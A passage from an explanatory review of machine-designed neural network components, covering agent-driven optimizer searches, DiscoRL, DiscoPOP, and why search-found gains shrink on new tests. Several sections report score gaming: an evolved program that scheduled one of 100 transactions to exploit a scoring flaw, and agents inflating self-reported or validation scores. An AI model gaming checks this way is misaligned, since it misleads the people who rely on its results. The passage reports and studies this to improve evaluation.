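In newer searches, language models propose the optimizers. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents. One suggests a hypothesis, for example that rescaling the rows of a table would help. Another writes candidate optimizers based on it, a third tests them and repairs the ones that fail, and the fourth reviews the results. The agents write in a small language made for optimizers, so a compiler can reject invalid candidates before any training. If the search gets stuck, the agents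 can add new operations to this language by combining existing ones.

The best design, RS-MR, is a modified version of Muon. It rescales each row of the running average before making the table orthogonal. It then shrinks the update for any block of weights where the running average and the latest gradient disagree.

Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest model in the search. It reached a validation loss of 0.7984 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.8029 for Muon, an improvement of 0.57%. The nine runners-up from the search also beat Muon, so RS-MR probably didn't win just because it was the luckiest of many candidates.

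The comparison with older optimizers is less convincing. AdamW's loss was 0.898, 12% higher than Muon's, and Lion's was 0.920. This seems inconsistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that a tuned AdamW performs nearly as well as Muon at this size. Li and colleagues don't describe tuning each optimizer separately, and they trained on only about three tokens per parameter. Poor settings could therefore explain much of the gap between AdamW and Muon, and better settings for Muon might also close its much smaller gap with RS-MR.

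Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, gave an agent the more open task of finding out whether Muon could make good use of the memory it saves by storing one running average instead of AdamW's two. The agent worked for over twenty hours without help and ran more than 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time. On a 124-million-parameter model, its best variant had about 5% lower perplexity than Muon, or about 0.05 lower loss. The gain persisted with different random starts and in a wider sweep of settings.

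About two of the five percentage points came from adding weight decay, which the Muon in the agent's starting code lacked. That code came from a benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, who had already shown that weight decay makes Muon much better. The other three points came from rescaling the running average before making it orthogonal, as RS-MR also does. At least three groups had published similar ideas. The agent found their papers and tested two of their methods against its own, but Zimmer and colleagues say they can't guarantee that its version is new.

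Both projects therefore made real but small improvements to an optimizer that people had invented. Neither has tested its variant on a large model.

### Rewriting the optimizer during training

In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) have an agent change the optimizer during training. Their system, OPAL, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to watch the training run and rewrite the optimizer's code when it sees a problem or an opportunity. It might respond to a sudden rise in the loss or give one part of the network a different update rule. OPAL learns nothing from earlier runs.

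They tried it on small language models from a project called Goldfish, which trains a separate model for each of 350 languages with the same standard recipe. These are the results for Amharic, in bits per sentence of unseen text, where lower is better:

| Method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Standard recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
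| OPAL, starting from that improved recipe | 80.73 |

Choosing a better learning rate alone gained 2.59 bits (third row), more than OPAL's improvement of 2.37 bits. Against this tuned baseline, OPAL contributed 0.16 bits, or about 0.2%, which could easily be noise.

OPAL got most of the benefit of the sweep in one training run, whereas a sweep trains the model several times. That would help someone with a new kind of model or dataset who has the budget for only one serious attempt. Bai and colleagues designed OPAL for this situation, where the agent's fees replace some of the cost of extra training.

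OPAL also improved two image generators. On one, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images fell from 2.18 to 1.83. Bai and colleagues point out that researchers in this field don't usually sweep optimizer settings, so the original recipe may have been as easy to improve as the one for Amharic. They report no baseline with swept settings for the image generators, so it is unclear how much of the gain a better learning rate alone would have produced.

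## Has search found better reinforcement learning rules and training objectives?

The strongest result for machine design may be DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule that Google DeepMind published in Nature in 2025. It beat the published human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and did well on games it had not trained on. There is much less evidence about how it performs outside games. Searches have also produced new objectives for training language models on people's preferences, but their gains are small enough that much of the improvement could be noise.

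### What a reinforcement learning rule does

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so the loss function has no correct answer to compare its output with. The learning rule has to create a target from the agent's experience instead.

DQN, a human-designed rule from 2015, trains a network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, and the network predicts another 10 from the position it leads to. DQN multiplies future reward by a discount factor, such as 0.99, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network had predicted 8, training moves the prediction towards 10.9. Building a target partly from the network's own predictions is called bootstrapping.

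### How DiscoRL works

Researchers had been using machine learning to find such rules for several years before DiscoRL. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes work going back to a learned loss function from 2018. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiscoRL's direct predecessor, Learned Policy Gradient, which learned a whole update rule on toy environments. That rule then trained agents to play Atari games, though the paper claims only "non-trivial performance" there.

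DiscoRL is itself a neural network, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) call the meta-network in *disco rl*. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the Nature paper, describes its inputs and outputs. The agent outputs its policy, which is the probability of each action, and two sets of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. The meta-network takes in these outputs over a short stretch of play, together with the rewards and whether the game ended. It then produces targets for the policy and both sets of numbers, and ordinary training moves the agent towards them.

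At first the meta-network's parameters are random, so its targets are useless. Training improves them with a meta-gradient, which measures how a small change to the rule would affect the performance of an agent that learns from it:

effect of the rule on performance = (effect of the rule on the agent's parameters) × (effect of those parameters on performance).

Suppose the rule has one parameter, η, and one update adds 2η to the agent's only parameter, θ. If the agent's score rises by 3 for each unit of θ, it rises by 6 for each unit of η, so training should increase η. DeepMind calculated how the rule's parameters affected the score through a series of updates and combined the results from a large population of agents, each playing in its own environment.

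Most choices of component can't be optimized by gradient descent, but DiscoRL's rule can because it is a neural network. This requires people to choose the network's form. DiscoRL also keeps much human-designed structure around the rule, including the agent's architecture, a conventional prediction of each action's value, and the measure of distance between outputs and targets.

The rule still learned to use the two sets of numbers that people had left undefined. These numbers often spike before large rewards and carry information about how random the agent's future actions will be. Changing the agent's later predictions also changes the current targets, so the rule had learned its own kind of bootstrapping.

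### Results on games

The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. New agents that learned with it scored 13.86 on those games, averaged over the middle half of the results, where 1 is the level of a human tester. This was higher than the scores of earlier human-designed rules, and training took less time than with MuZero, a strong human-designed system that plans ahead. Because the rule was trained on the same games, the result could partly reflect overfitting.

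The tests on other games are better evidence. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, without any rewards or subtasks designed for it.

DeepMind then trained a second version, Disco103, on the Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on all the other benchmarks. The gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are unsurprising because these were added to its training, but neither version had trained on Crafter, NetHack or Sokoban. Disco103 reached human level on Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero's performance on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

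| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 57 | 103 |
| Agents in the population | 128 | 206 |
| Computing used | 1,024 TPUv3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours |

Oh and colleagues report that rules improve with the number, variety and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. This matters for the optimists' argument because it suggests that developers could get better rules by using more computing. But the comparison between the two versions can't show which of these factors made the difference, because Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computing. It also doesn't show how long the improvement would continue.

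People designed all 103 environments, which could limit this kind of scaling. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) instead used 16 games whose behaviour and rewards came from random neural networks. The resulting rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, but worse than DQN on 25 of them. However, the search used only 225 million steps of play, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57.

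There are good reasons for machine design to do better here than with activation functions or optimizers. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning is prone to instability and often borrows algorithms from other kinds of machine learning, which don't quite fit. Theory also offers little help in choosing what an agent should predict besides future reward. A search therefore has weaker human designs to beat and more unexplored options. DeepMind also compared DiscoRL with the best published rules, which is a harder test than beating a default such as ReLU.

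### Tests by other researchers

DeepMind released Disco103, so other people have been able to test it. Gaspard used it to train small agents on six tasks and compared it with DQN, using five agents for each method. Higher scores are better:

| Task | DQN | Disco103 | Gaspard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
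| Q*bert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

A ten-year-old human design won four of the six, including two Atari games. But the conditions were very different from DeepMind's. Gaspard's agents learned from the game machine's memory instead of the screen and had 4 million decisions per game, while DeepMind's evaluation ran for 200 million steps. So the table doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, but it suggests Disco103 isn't a safe replacement for older rules in small experiments.

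Another objection is that the rule is opaque. Lion fits in three lines, but nobody can read Disco103's method from its parameters, so Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, investigated it by experiment. Disco103 has a memory that lasts throughout an agent's training. With the memory working, agents learned a simple catching game when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, they learned only with factors from 1 to 1,000, so the memory seems to help the rule cope with very small rewards.

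Luo also reversed the game's controls partway through training. Disco103 recovered better than DQN, with a lead of 0.52 on a normalised measure, but this was because DQN had been set to learn from a larger store of old experience, most of which became misleading when the controls changed. With stores of equal size, DQN led by 0.09, and when Luo emptied the store at the switch, DQN led by 0.32.

The evidence beyond single-player games is mixed and comes from simulations. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the human-designed rule PPO, on tasks where agents learn to cooperate. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO did better with the partner it had trained with, but with unfamiliar partners Disco103 scored 10.0 and MAPPO 3.0. In a navigation task for simulated robots, MAPPO did better in short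 training runs, but Disco103 was slightly ahead when training lasted eight times as long.

The most commercially important use of reinforcement learning is now training language models. Luo notes that developers do this with human-designed objectives such as PPO and GRPO. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, while an Atari agent has at most 18 actions. None of these studies tests whether Disco103 would work for training language models.

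### DiscoPOP

Language models also learn from people's preferences. The data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person preferred. The usual objective, direct preference optimization (DPO), is

loss = log(1 + e^(−x)), where x = βρ.

Here ρ measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since this stage of training began. The setting β controls how strongly a given shift affects the loss.

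In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for a better training objective. They showed it some existing objectives with their scores and asked it to write a new one in code. If the code passed some basic checks, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, scored the model's answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, and gave GPT-4 the score before asking again. They tested about 100 objectives this way.

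The one they named DiscoPOP mixes DPO's loss with an exponential:

loss = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + s · e^(−x), where s = σ(x/0.05).

The sigmoid σ makes the mixture almost all DPO when x is well below zero and almost all exponential when it is well above. The result has an odd shape:

| x | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| −0.1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
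| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

DPO's loss always falls as the model moves towards the preferred answer, but DiscoPOP's has a hump. Training starts at x = 0, where the loss is still rising, so the first steps push the model slightly towards the rejected answers. A person would probably have discarded this formula immediately. Lu and colleagues were surprised by the shape too, though they suggest it might help by making training more varied.

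The hump can also harm training. The search always used a β of 0.05, which puts the uphill stretch between a ρ of about −2.4 and 1.4. At a β of 0.01, the stretch is five times as wide. When Lu and colleagues used that setting to train a model to write positive film reviews, the model got stuck writing mostly negative ones. At a β of 2.5 or more, training collapsed.

The table below compares DiscoPOP with two models trained using DPO, one by Lu and colleagues and one already published by the company Hugging Face. AlpacaEval, like MT-Bench, uses a language model as the judge.

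| Test | DPO, Lu and colleagues | DPO, Hugging Face | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.89 | 7.81 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval, % of wins against GPT-4 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| The same, adjusted for answer length | 12.8 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| AlpacaEval, % of wins against the model before preference training, adjusted for length | 63.3 | 59.9 | 65.2 |

DiscoPOP scores highest in every row, but in three of the four rows its lead over the better DPO model is smaller than the gap between the two DPO models, which use the same objective. In the fourth, the unadjusted comparison with GPT-4, DiscoPOP leads by 1.2 points, and each score has a standard error of about one point. On summarising forum posts, a task the search had not used, Lu and colleagues' DPO model did slightly better than DiscoPOP, winning 88.3% of comparisons with human-preferred summaries, while DiscoPOP won 87.6%.

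DiscoPOP's results also reflect a selection effect. It ranked only sixth among the new objectives on MT-Bench, and Lu and colleagues singled it out because it did well on the later tests. The objective that ranked first on MT-Bench won only 10.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, a smaller share than either DPO model did.

Human-designed alternatives haven't clearly done better. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants, not including DiscoPOP, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each. None did significantly better than DPO on school mathematics problems after a correction for the number of comparisons. One variant, SimPO, was 11.5 points worse than DPO on this model but two points better on a 7-billion-parameter model. A search that scored objectives on the smaller model would have rejected SimPO. The formula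 may matter little for preference training, in which case neither people nor programs would gain much by looking for a better one.

Researchers have also searched for better training objectives for image classification. In *Improved Learning Through Neural Component Search*, Morgan evolved several that beat cross-entropy on the CIFAR datasets. In work by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4 combined two known ideas, softened labels and squared error, into an objective that also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.

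### Which search method works best?

DiscoRL trains a network to serve as the learning rule, while DiscoPOP has a language model write the training objective. Goldie and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2025 study, using the DiscoPOP loop with o3-mini for the second. They also tried distillation, which trains another network, or fits a formula, to imitate the learned rule's outputs.

| What the search designed | Best on the environments used in the search | Best on other environments |
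|---|---|---|
| The part of PPO that limits changes to the policy | Trained network or an imitation of it | Language model |
| An optimizer with few inputs | Language model | Language model |
| An optimizer with many inputs, no memory | Trained network or an imitation of it | Trained network or an imitation of it |
| An optimizer with many inputs and a memory | Trained network | Language model |
| A whole update rule (Learned Policy Gradient) | Not compared | Imitation of the trained network |

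The language model needed the fewest evaluations, typically tens of candidates, far fewer than the search for Lion. Training a network took many more steps of play. Imitating the trained network required no further play and sometimes produced a rule that worked better on other tasks, but distilling it into a formula worked poorly when the rule had many inputs.

The language model did well on new environments partly because it stayed close to a human design. Its best optimizer with a memory was very similar to Adam, which it started from, and versions that used more of the available inputs did much worse. The language model also had a learning rate tuned for each environment, including the test environments. It needed a good human design to start from, so Goldie and colleagues couldn't try it on Learned Policy Gradient. They ran each search only once, and newer language models may well do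 better.

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on a harder task. The models had to write components, including reinforcement learning objectives, usually without a human version to start from. None matched the standard human-designed components overall, and they fell further behind on datasets they hadn't seen during the search. They often failed to produce working code.

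Starting from working human code avoids that problem, but the result then depends heavily on how good that code is. In *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote up to five parts of existing reinforcement learning algorithms and improved performance on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For nine of the tasks, the researchers ran the search twice, once from their own version of the human-designed algorithm SAC and once from stronger open-source versions. The median gain was 20.1% from their own version and 2.6% from the stronger ones.

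In one of these tasks, a simulated cheetah learns to run. The search raised the score of the researchers' own version of SAC from 302 to 647, but the open-source version scored 713 before any search. Starting from the open-source version, the search reached 856. Each evolved score is the best of up to five finalists, chosen on the same three runs that the paper reports, so the gains, especially the smaller ones, could be luck.

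## Why do gains found by search often shrink elsewhere?

Many of the machine-designed components described so far did better in the experiments that introduced them than in later ones. Four causes can produce this pattern: the search picked a candidate that scored best partly by luck, the researchers tuned the baseline less than the new component, the proxy task differed from the target task, or the gain depended on model size. Each cause needs its own remedy. All four also affect components that people design, so a shrinking gain isn't in itself evidence against machine design.

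### The luckiest candidate

Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and chance alone gives their validation losses a standard deviation σ of 0.001. Most of them score close to the baseline, but the search keeps only the best. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best candidate looks better than the baseline by this much on average:

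| Candidates tested | Luck of the best one | Apparent improvement in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 0.0039 |

With 1,000 candidates, the winner looks 0.0032 better although the search has found nothing. If somebody trains it again, the expected improvement is zero.

Real candidates also differ in quality. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true quality. The measured scores then have a variance of τ² + σ², and only τ² of that comes from quality. So when a candidate scores above the average candidate, the share of its lead that is real is, on average,

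τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The next table applies this to the best of 1,000 candidates, with σ still at 0.001 and the average candidate assumed to be as good as the baseline.

| Spread of true quality, τ | Share of the lead that is real | Apparent improvement | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 20% | 0.0036 | 0.0007 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |
| 0.002 | 80% | 0.0072 | 0.0058 |

In practice, most changes to a working network make it worse, which makes the correction larger. Suppose the candidates are on average 0.002 worse than the baseline, τ equals σ, and one candidate looks 0.003 better than the baseline. That candidate is 0.005 ahead of the average candidate, and half of that lead is probably luck. The best estimate of its true gain over the baseline is therefore only 0.0005.

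The remedy is to train promising candidates again with new random starts. Averaging k runs divides σ² by k. When τ is 0.0005, using 1,000 runs to train 250 candidates four times each yields a real improvement of about 0.0010, compared with 0.0007 for training 1,000 candidates once each. When τ is 0.002, testing more candidates works slightly better than repeating runs. Repeated runs therefore help most when candidates are nearly equal, as they probably are once people have refined a component for years.

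*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured this effect on agent scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. The searches chose scaffolds by their scores on mathematics contest problems, with only three evaluations of each scaffold. On problems from the following year, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10%, compared with about 5% for a human-designed scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The newer problems were probably harder, which would lower accuracy for both. But the searched scaffolds also scored lower on the original problems over ten evaluations, so luck had inflated their first scores. Re-evaluating only the top 20% of candidates led to a better choice, at about half the cost of evaluating every candidate more thoroughly.

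*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes searches for reward functions, which define a reinforcement learning agent's goal. An evolutionary method's best candidate scored 0.707, and random search's best scored 0.610. With ten new random starts per training task instead of three, all three evolutionary finalists scored lower and all three from random search scored higher. This left random search slightly ahead, at 0.632 to 0.596. Luck in the original scores can explain why the evolutionary finalists fell, but not why the others rose. The new set of random starts may have affected both.

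### More runs, and flaws in the test

Which search method looks best can also depend on the number of runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems in which language models evolve programs, running each system 40 times on each of five optimization problems, with 200 rounds per run. Papers in this field typically report one run, or at most three.

On a problem about the cost of sending data between clouds, a system called EvoX ranked last of the three systems with one run, but first when each system kept the best of 40. The ranking changed on most of the problems. A comparison between systems therefore means little unless they had the same number of runs, and even then the result may hold only for that number.

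The most impressive result came from a flaw in the test. Each program had to schedule 100 transactions as quickly as possible, but the scoring code didn't check that all 100 were scheduled. One system's best program scheduled only one and scored more than four times as high as any other system's program. Only two of that system's 40 runs found this trick, so a single run would probably have missed it. Training or running the winning program again doesn't reveal the flaw, because the program exploits it every time. Somebody has to read the program or test it another way.

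These were scheduling and geometry problems, but the same danger arises in any search that keeps whatever scores highest, including searches for neural network components. For example, the activation function Turbulent did very well on small curve-fitting problems but badly on images.

Errors can also build up during a search. *AutoScientists* (2026) points out that when a team of agents builds on a shared best design, a design that won by luck distorts every later comparison. Its agents accept an improvement immediately if it exceeds two standard deviations of the noise, and otherwise repeat the run. That threshold is too low for a large search, because about 23 of 1,000 candidates that are only as good as a fixed baseline would pass it by luck.

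Gains from searches that advance in small steps should be especially likely to shrink elsewhere. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 language models used to drive an evolutionary search and found that the best ones made frequent small improvements instead of rare large ones. In network training, such improvements can easily be smaller than the noise.

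Researchers can credit a real improvement to the wrong cause. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several independent programs for the same idea, then compared the program that a search would have selected with newly written ones. On 31 classification tasks, the selected program was ahead by 0.38 or 0.45 percentage points, depending on how the agents worked, so some of the gain came from that particular program rather than the idea. The size of this effect is uncertain, because in one version of the analysis it fell from 0.33 points to 0.01 when they removed a single task.

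### Baselines with less tuning

A search can benefit from a badly tuned baseline even when it never changes a setting. The doubled ReLU, for example, benefited from a learning rate that was too low. An ordinary sweep of learning rates removed nearly all of OPAL's advantage on Amharic.

Gains from human-designed components shrink too. Wen and colleagues list nine optimizers whose designers claimed at least twice AdamW's speed, but the largest speedup Wen and colleagues measured was 1.4 times. Earlier, LAMB's designers reported that their optimizer for very large batches beat Adam at batch sizes of 16,384 and above. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) reported that Adam, with five of its settings tuned, reached a lower loss than LAMB at a batch size of 32,768 (1.277 versus 1.342).

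To treat all eleven optimizers equally, Wen and colleagues tuned each one by changing one setting at a time, keeping the best value, and cycling through the settings until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* that a truly useful improvement should work without careful tuning. They tested more than 40 changes to the transformer with the same settings throughout. To check whether the fixed settings had been unfair, they tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which had performed poorly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

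This argument is more convincing for architectures than for optimizers. Lion needs a much lower learning rate than AdamW, so using the same rate for both would be arbitrary.

### Proxy tasks unlike the target

A search improves whatever it measures, and the proxy task differs from the target in more than size. Batch size, for example, may affect which optimizer does best. In two optimizer benchmarks from 2025, Semenov and colleagues found that MARS and AdEMAMix, both modified versions of AdamW, did better than Muon, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon did better than MARS. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with 20,000 to 100,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS and AdEMAMix reduce that noise by averaging. A search that ran on a few processors with small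 batches could therefore choose an optimizer that does worse than others on a large cluster.

Optimizer rankings can also change with the length of training. Muon was the best optimizer when models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160 or more. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Stopping runs early to save money may therefore give the wrong ranking.

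Even validation loss is a proxy for the abilities users care about. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of attention that replaces its usual normalizing step. The validation loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy on 12 benchmarks fell from 48% to 32%. A search that ranked designs by loss alone would have scored this design as only slightly worse than the original.

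Two designs can also score the same on the proxy but perform differently elsewhere. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) describes a search for kernels, which are formulas that measure how similar two data points are. On the validation tasks, the best discovered kernel had a prediction error of 0.540, almost the same as the 0.538 of a neural network trained for the same job. On six unfamiliar families of tasks, the kernel's error was 0.601 and the network's was 0.632. Other discovered kernels had errors of up to 0.676, so a good score during the search did not guarantee a low error on unfamiliar tasks.

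Researchers can make gains more likely to carry over by scoring candidates on several different tasks and keeping other tasks for a final test. The EvoNorm search, for example, trained every serious candidate in three networks. Narang and colleagues also recommend testing a new component in several unrelated codebases, because a gain may depend on unreported details.

### Other codebases and larger models

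Narang and colleagues found that promising components rarely pass such a test. They kept nearly every model close to a 223-million-parameter baseline transformer in either parameter count or computation. Most changes gave no meaningful improvement in loss or on later tasks. Many of those that helped were small changes, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase they used. They asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

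Two of the components, Swish and the Evolved Transformer, came from automated searches. An evolutionary search developed the Evolved Transformer from the original transformer. The table compares both with some human designs. Lower is better for loss, and higher is better in the other columns.

| Design | Final loss | Language understanding | Summarising | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ReLU | 1.838 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 26.6 |
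| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.7 | 10.8 | 26.6 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 73.8 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| GELU | 1.838 | 75.8 | 17.9 | 26.5 |
| Gated layer, no activation function | 1.798 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 26.5 |
| Gated layer with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 | 76.0 | 18.2 | 27.0 |

The Evolved Transformer was much worse at summarising and no better at translation. Swish did about as well as ReLU overall. SwiGLU had the lowest loss of the designs in the table, but a gated layer with no activation function achieved about 80% of its improvement over ReLU. So SwiGLU's success owes more to the gate, which people designed, than to Swish. The same is true of Swish's current use, which is mostly within SwiGLU.

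Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise five years later with 19 newer changes and larger models. They first trained the baseline three times to measure the noise, which was about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. At 1.2 billion parameters, six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Only two of the six remained significant after correcting for this, and one of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

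The machine-designed component in this test was squared ReLU, from the Primer search. It scored 48.8%, against 48.3% for a baseline with SwiGLU, but the difference was not significant after the correction. At 3 billion parameters, it scored 50.8% against the baseline's 49.9%. All seven promising changes that completed training at this larger size kept their lead, and every lead grew. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better. But the smallest lead was more than four times the noise measured at 1.2 billion parameters, so luck probably doesn't fully explain the results.

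Gains can therefore grow with scale as well as shrink. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation various designs need to reach the same loss. They describe each design's loss L as a function of the computation C:

L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α).

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of training could remove. If two designs differ only in A, the better one saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. If it also has a larger α, the saving grows with scale.

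The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By contrast, an early-style transformer and a modern one, which differ in their activation function, normalization and two other features, had almost the same α. Most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured reduced computation by less than half, whatever the scale.

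Those improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold saving relative to the LSTM, but the combined design achieved only a 7.9-fold saving. A new component may lose much of its advantage because the target model already has one that does part of the same job.

These models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer was worth a factor of 352 at 2023 levels of computation, but they extrapolate that figure far beyond the experiments, and a small error in α would change it greatly. They also acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the LSTM.

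Small proxy tasks let through components that don't help large models. If the general pattern is right, they can also hide the most valuable components, and the record of shrinking gains doesn't include these misses. A search among small models would detect only a fraction of the transformer's eventual advantage, and it would discard a design that is worse at small sizes and better at large ones. Testing at several sizes addresses both errors because it shows whether a gain is growing or shrinking. The search for Lion did part of this by testing programs on increasingly large tasks, but it promoted only programs that had already won on the small task.

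### Does search make the problem worse?

Defenders of machine design can reply that these are faults of evaluation. Most of the changes that failed in the two transformer studies were human designs, and so were LAMB and the nine optimizers claimed to double AdamW's speed. A fair test would compare how much the gains from machine and human designs shrink under the same conditions, and hardly anyone has done this for network components.

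Search is especially prone to luck because it tests so many candidates. But the effect of luck grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 1,000 equally good candidates benefits about twice as much as the best of ten. Human research also involves more selection than it seems to. A published component may be the best of dozens that its inventor tried, and journals and readers then select again among inventors. Nobody records how many attempts failed, but a search program can log every candidate, so researchers can correct for the number of tests.

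Programs can also repeat runs with little extra compute. After a search with 1,000 candidates, training the top ten another 16 times each would add 160 runs, or 16%. If all ten were equally good, luck would make the best one look only about 0.0004 better than it is, instead of 0.0032. A final set of runs with the winner alone would remove that remaining bias. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an agent measures the noise before it starts and retests its best few designs with new random starts.

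There is good evidence that better evaluation helps. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 data science competitions. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, they beat 57% of human entrants on average after one day and 56% after three. With fixed validation data and hidden answers, they beat 72% after one day and 76% after three. Choosing the final entry on data the search had never used made little further difference, so the earlier problem was mostly noise and faulty scoring rather than memorisation of the validation data.

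Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. One agent searched for a good way to train a model, and another tried to reproduce the result from a very short description. A language-model training recipe with about 30 unusual settings could be compressed to 16 tokens without losing any performance on new data. A description that short can't hold many quirks of the validation data. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 models scored over 10% better on that data than on new data, and those gains disappeared in the reproductions.

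Such short descriptions work because the second agent can already interpret terms like "Muon" and "ReLU²". A component unlike anything people have used would need a longer description, so this protection may be weakest for the designs that optimists hope to find.

Repeating runs also can't correct an unsuitable proxy task. With such a proxy, a stronger search may do more harm than a weak one, because it is more likely to find changes that raise the score without helping on the target, as with the program that skipped 99 transactions. A person inventing a component usually has some reason to expect it to work elsewhere, though many human designs have failed despite such reasons. The surest check for either kind of design is a comparison on the target itself. For the largest language models, that takes at least one extra full training run, so developers usually have to rely on the trend across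 smaller models.

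## Can AI agents beat people at speeding up a small model's training?

In May 2026, AI agents narrowly beat people's best result in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The agents used methods that people had published. Three months later people were ahead again, although the best agent had matched most of their progress without access to the internet.

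The speedrun deals fairly well with weak baselines and luck, two causes of shrinking gains. Each new entry has to beat a design that many people have already tuned and pass a statistical test. The contest does not address scale, since its main model has only 124 million parameters.

### The contest and its tracks

Keller Jordan, one of Muon's designers, created the speedrun, which began in May 2024. On the main track, contestants compete to train a GPT model to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, in the shortest time on eight H100 processors. They have changed almost every part of the training program, including the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code that runs on the processors. A medium track uses a model with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92.

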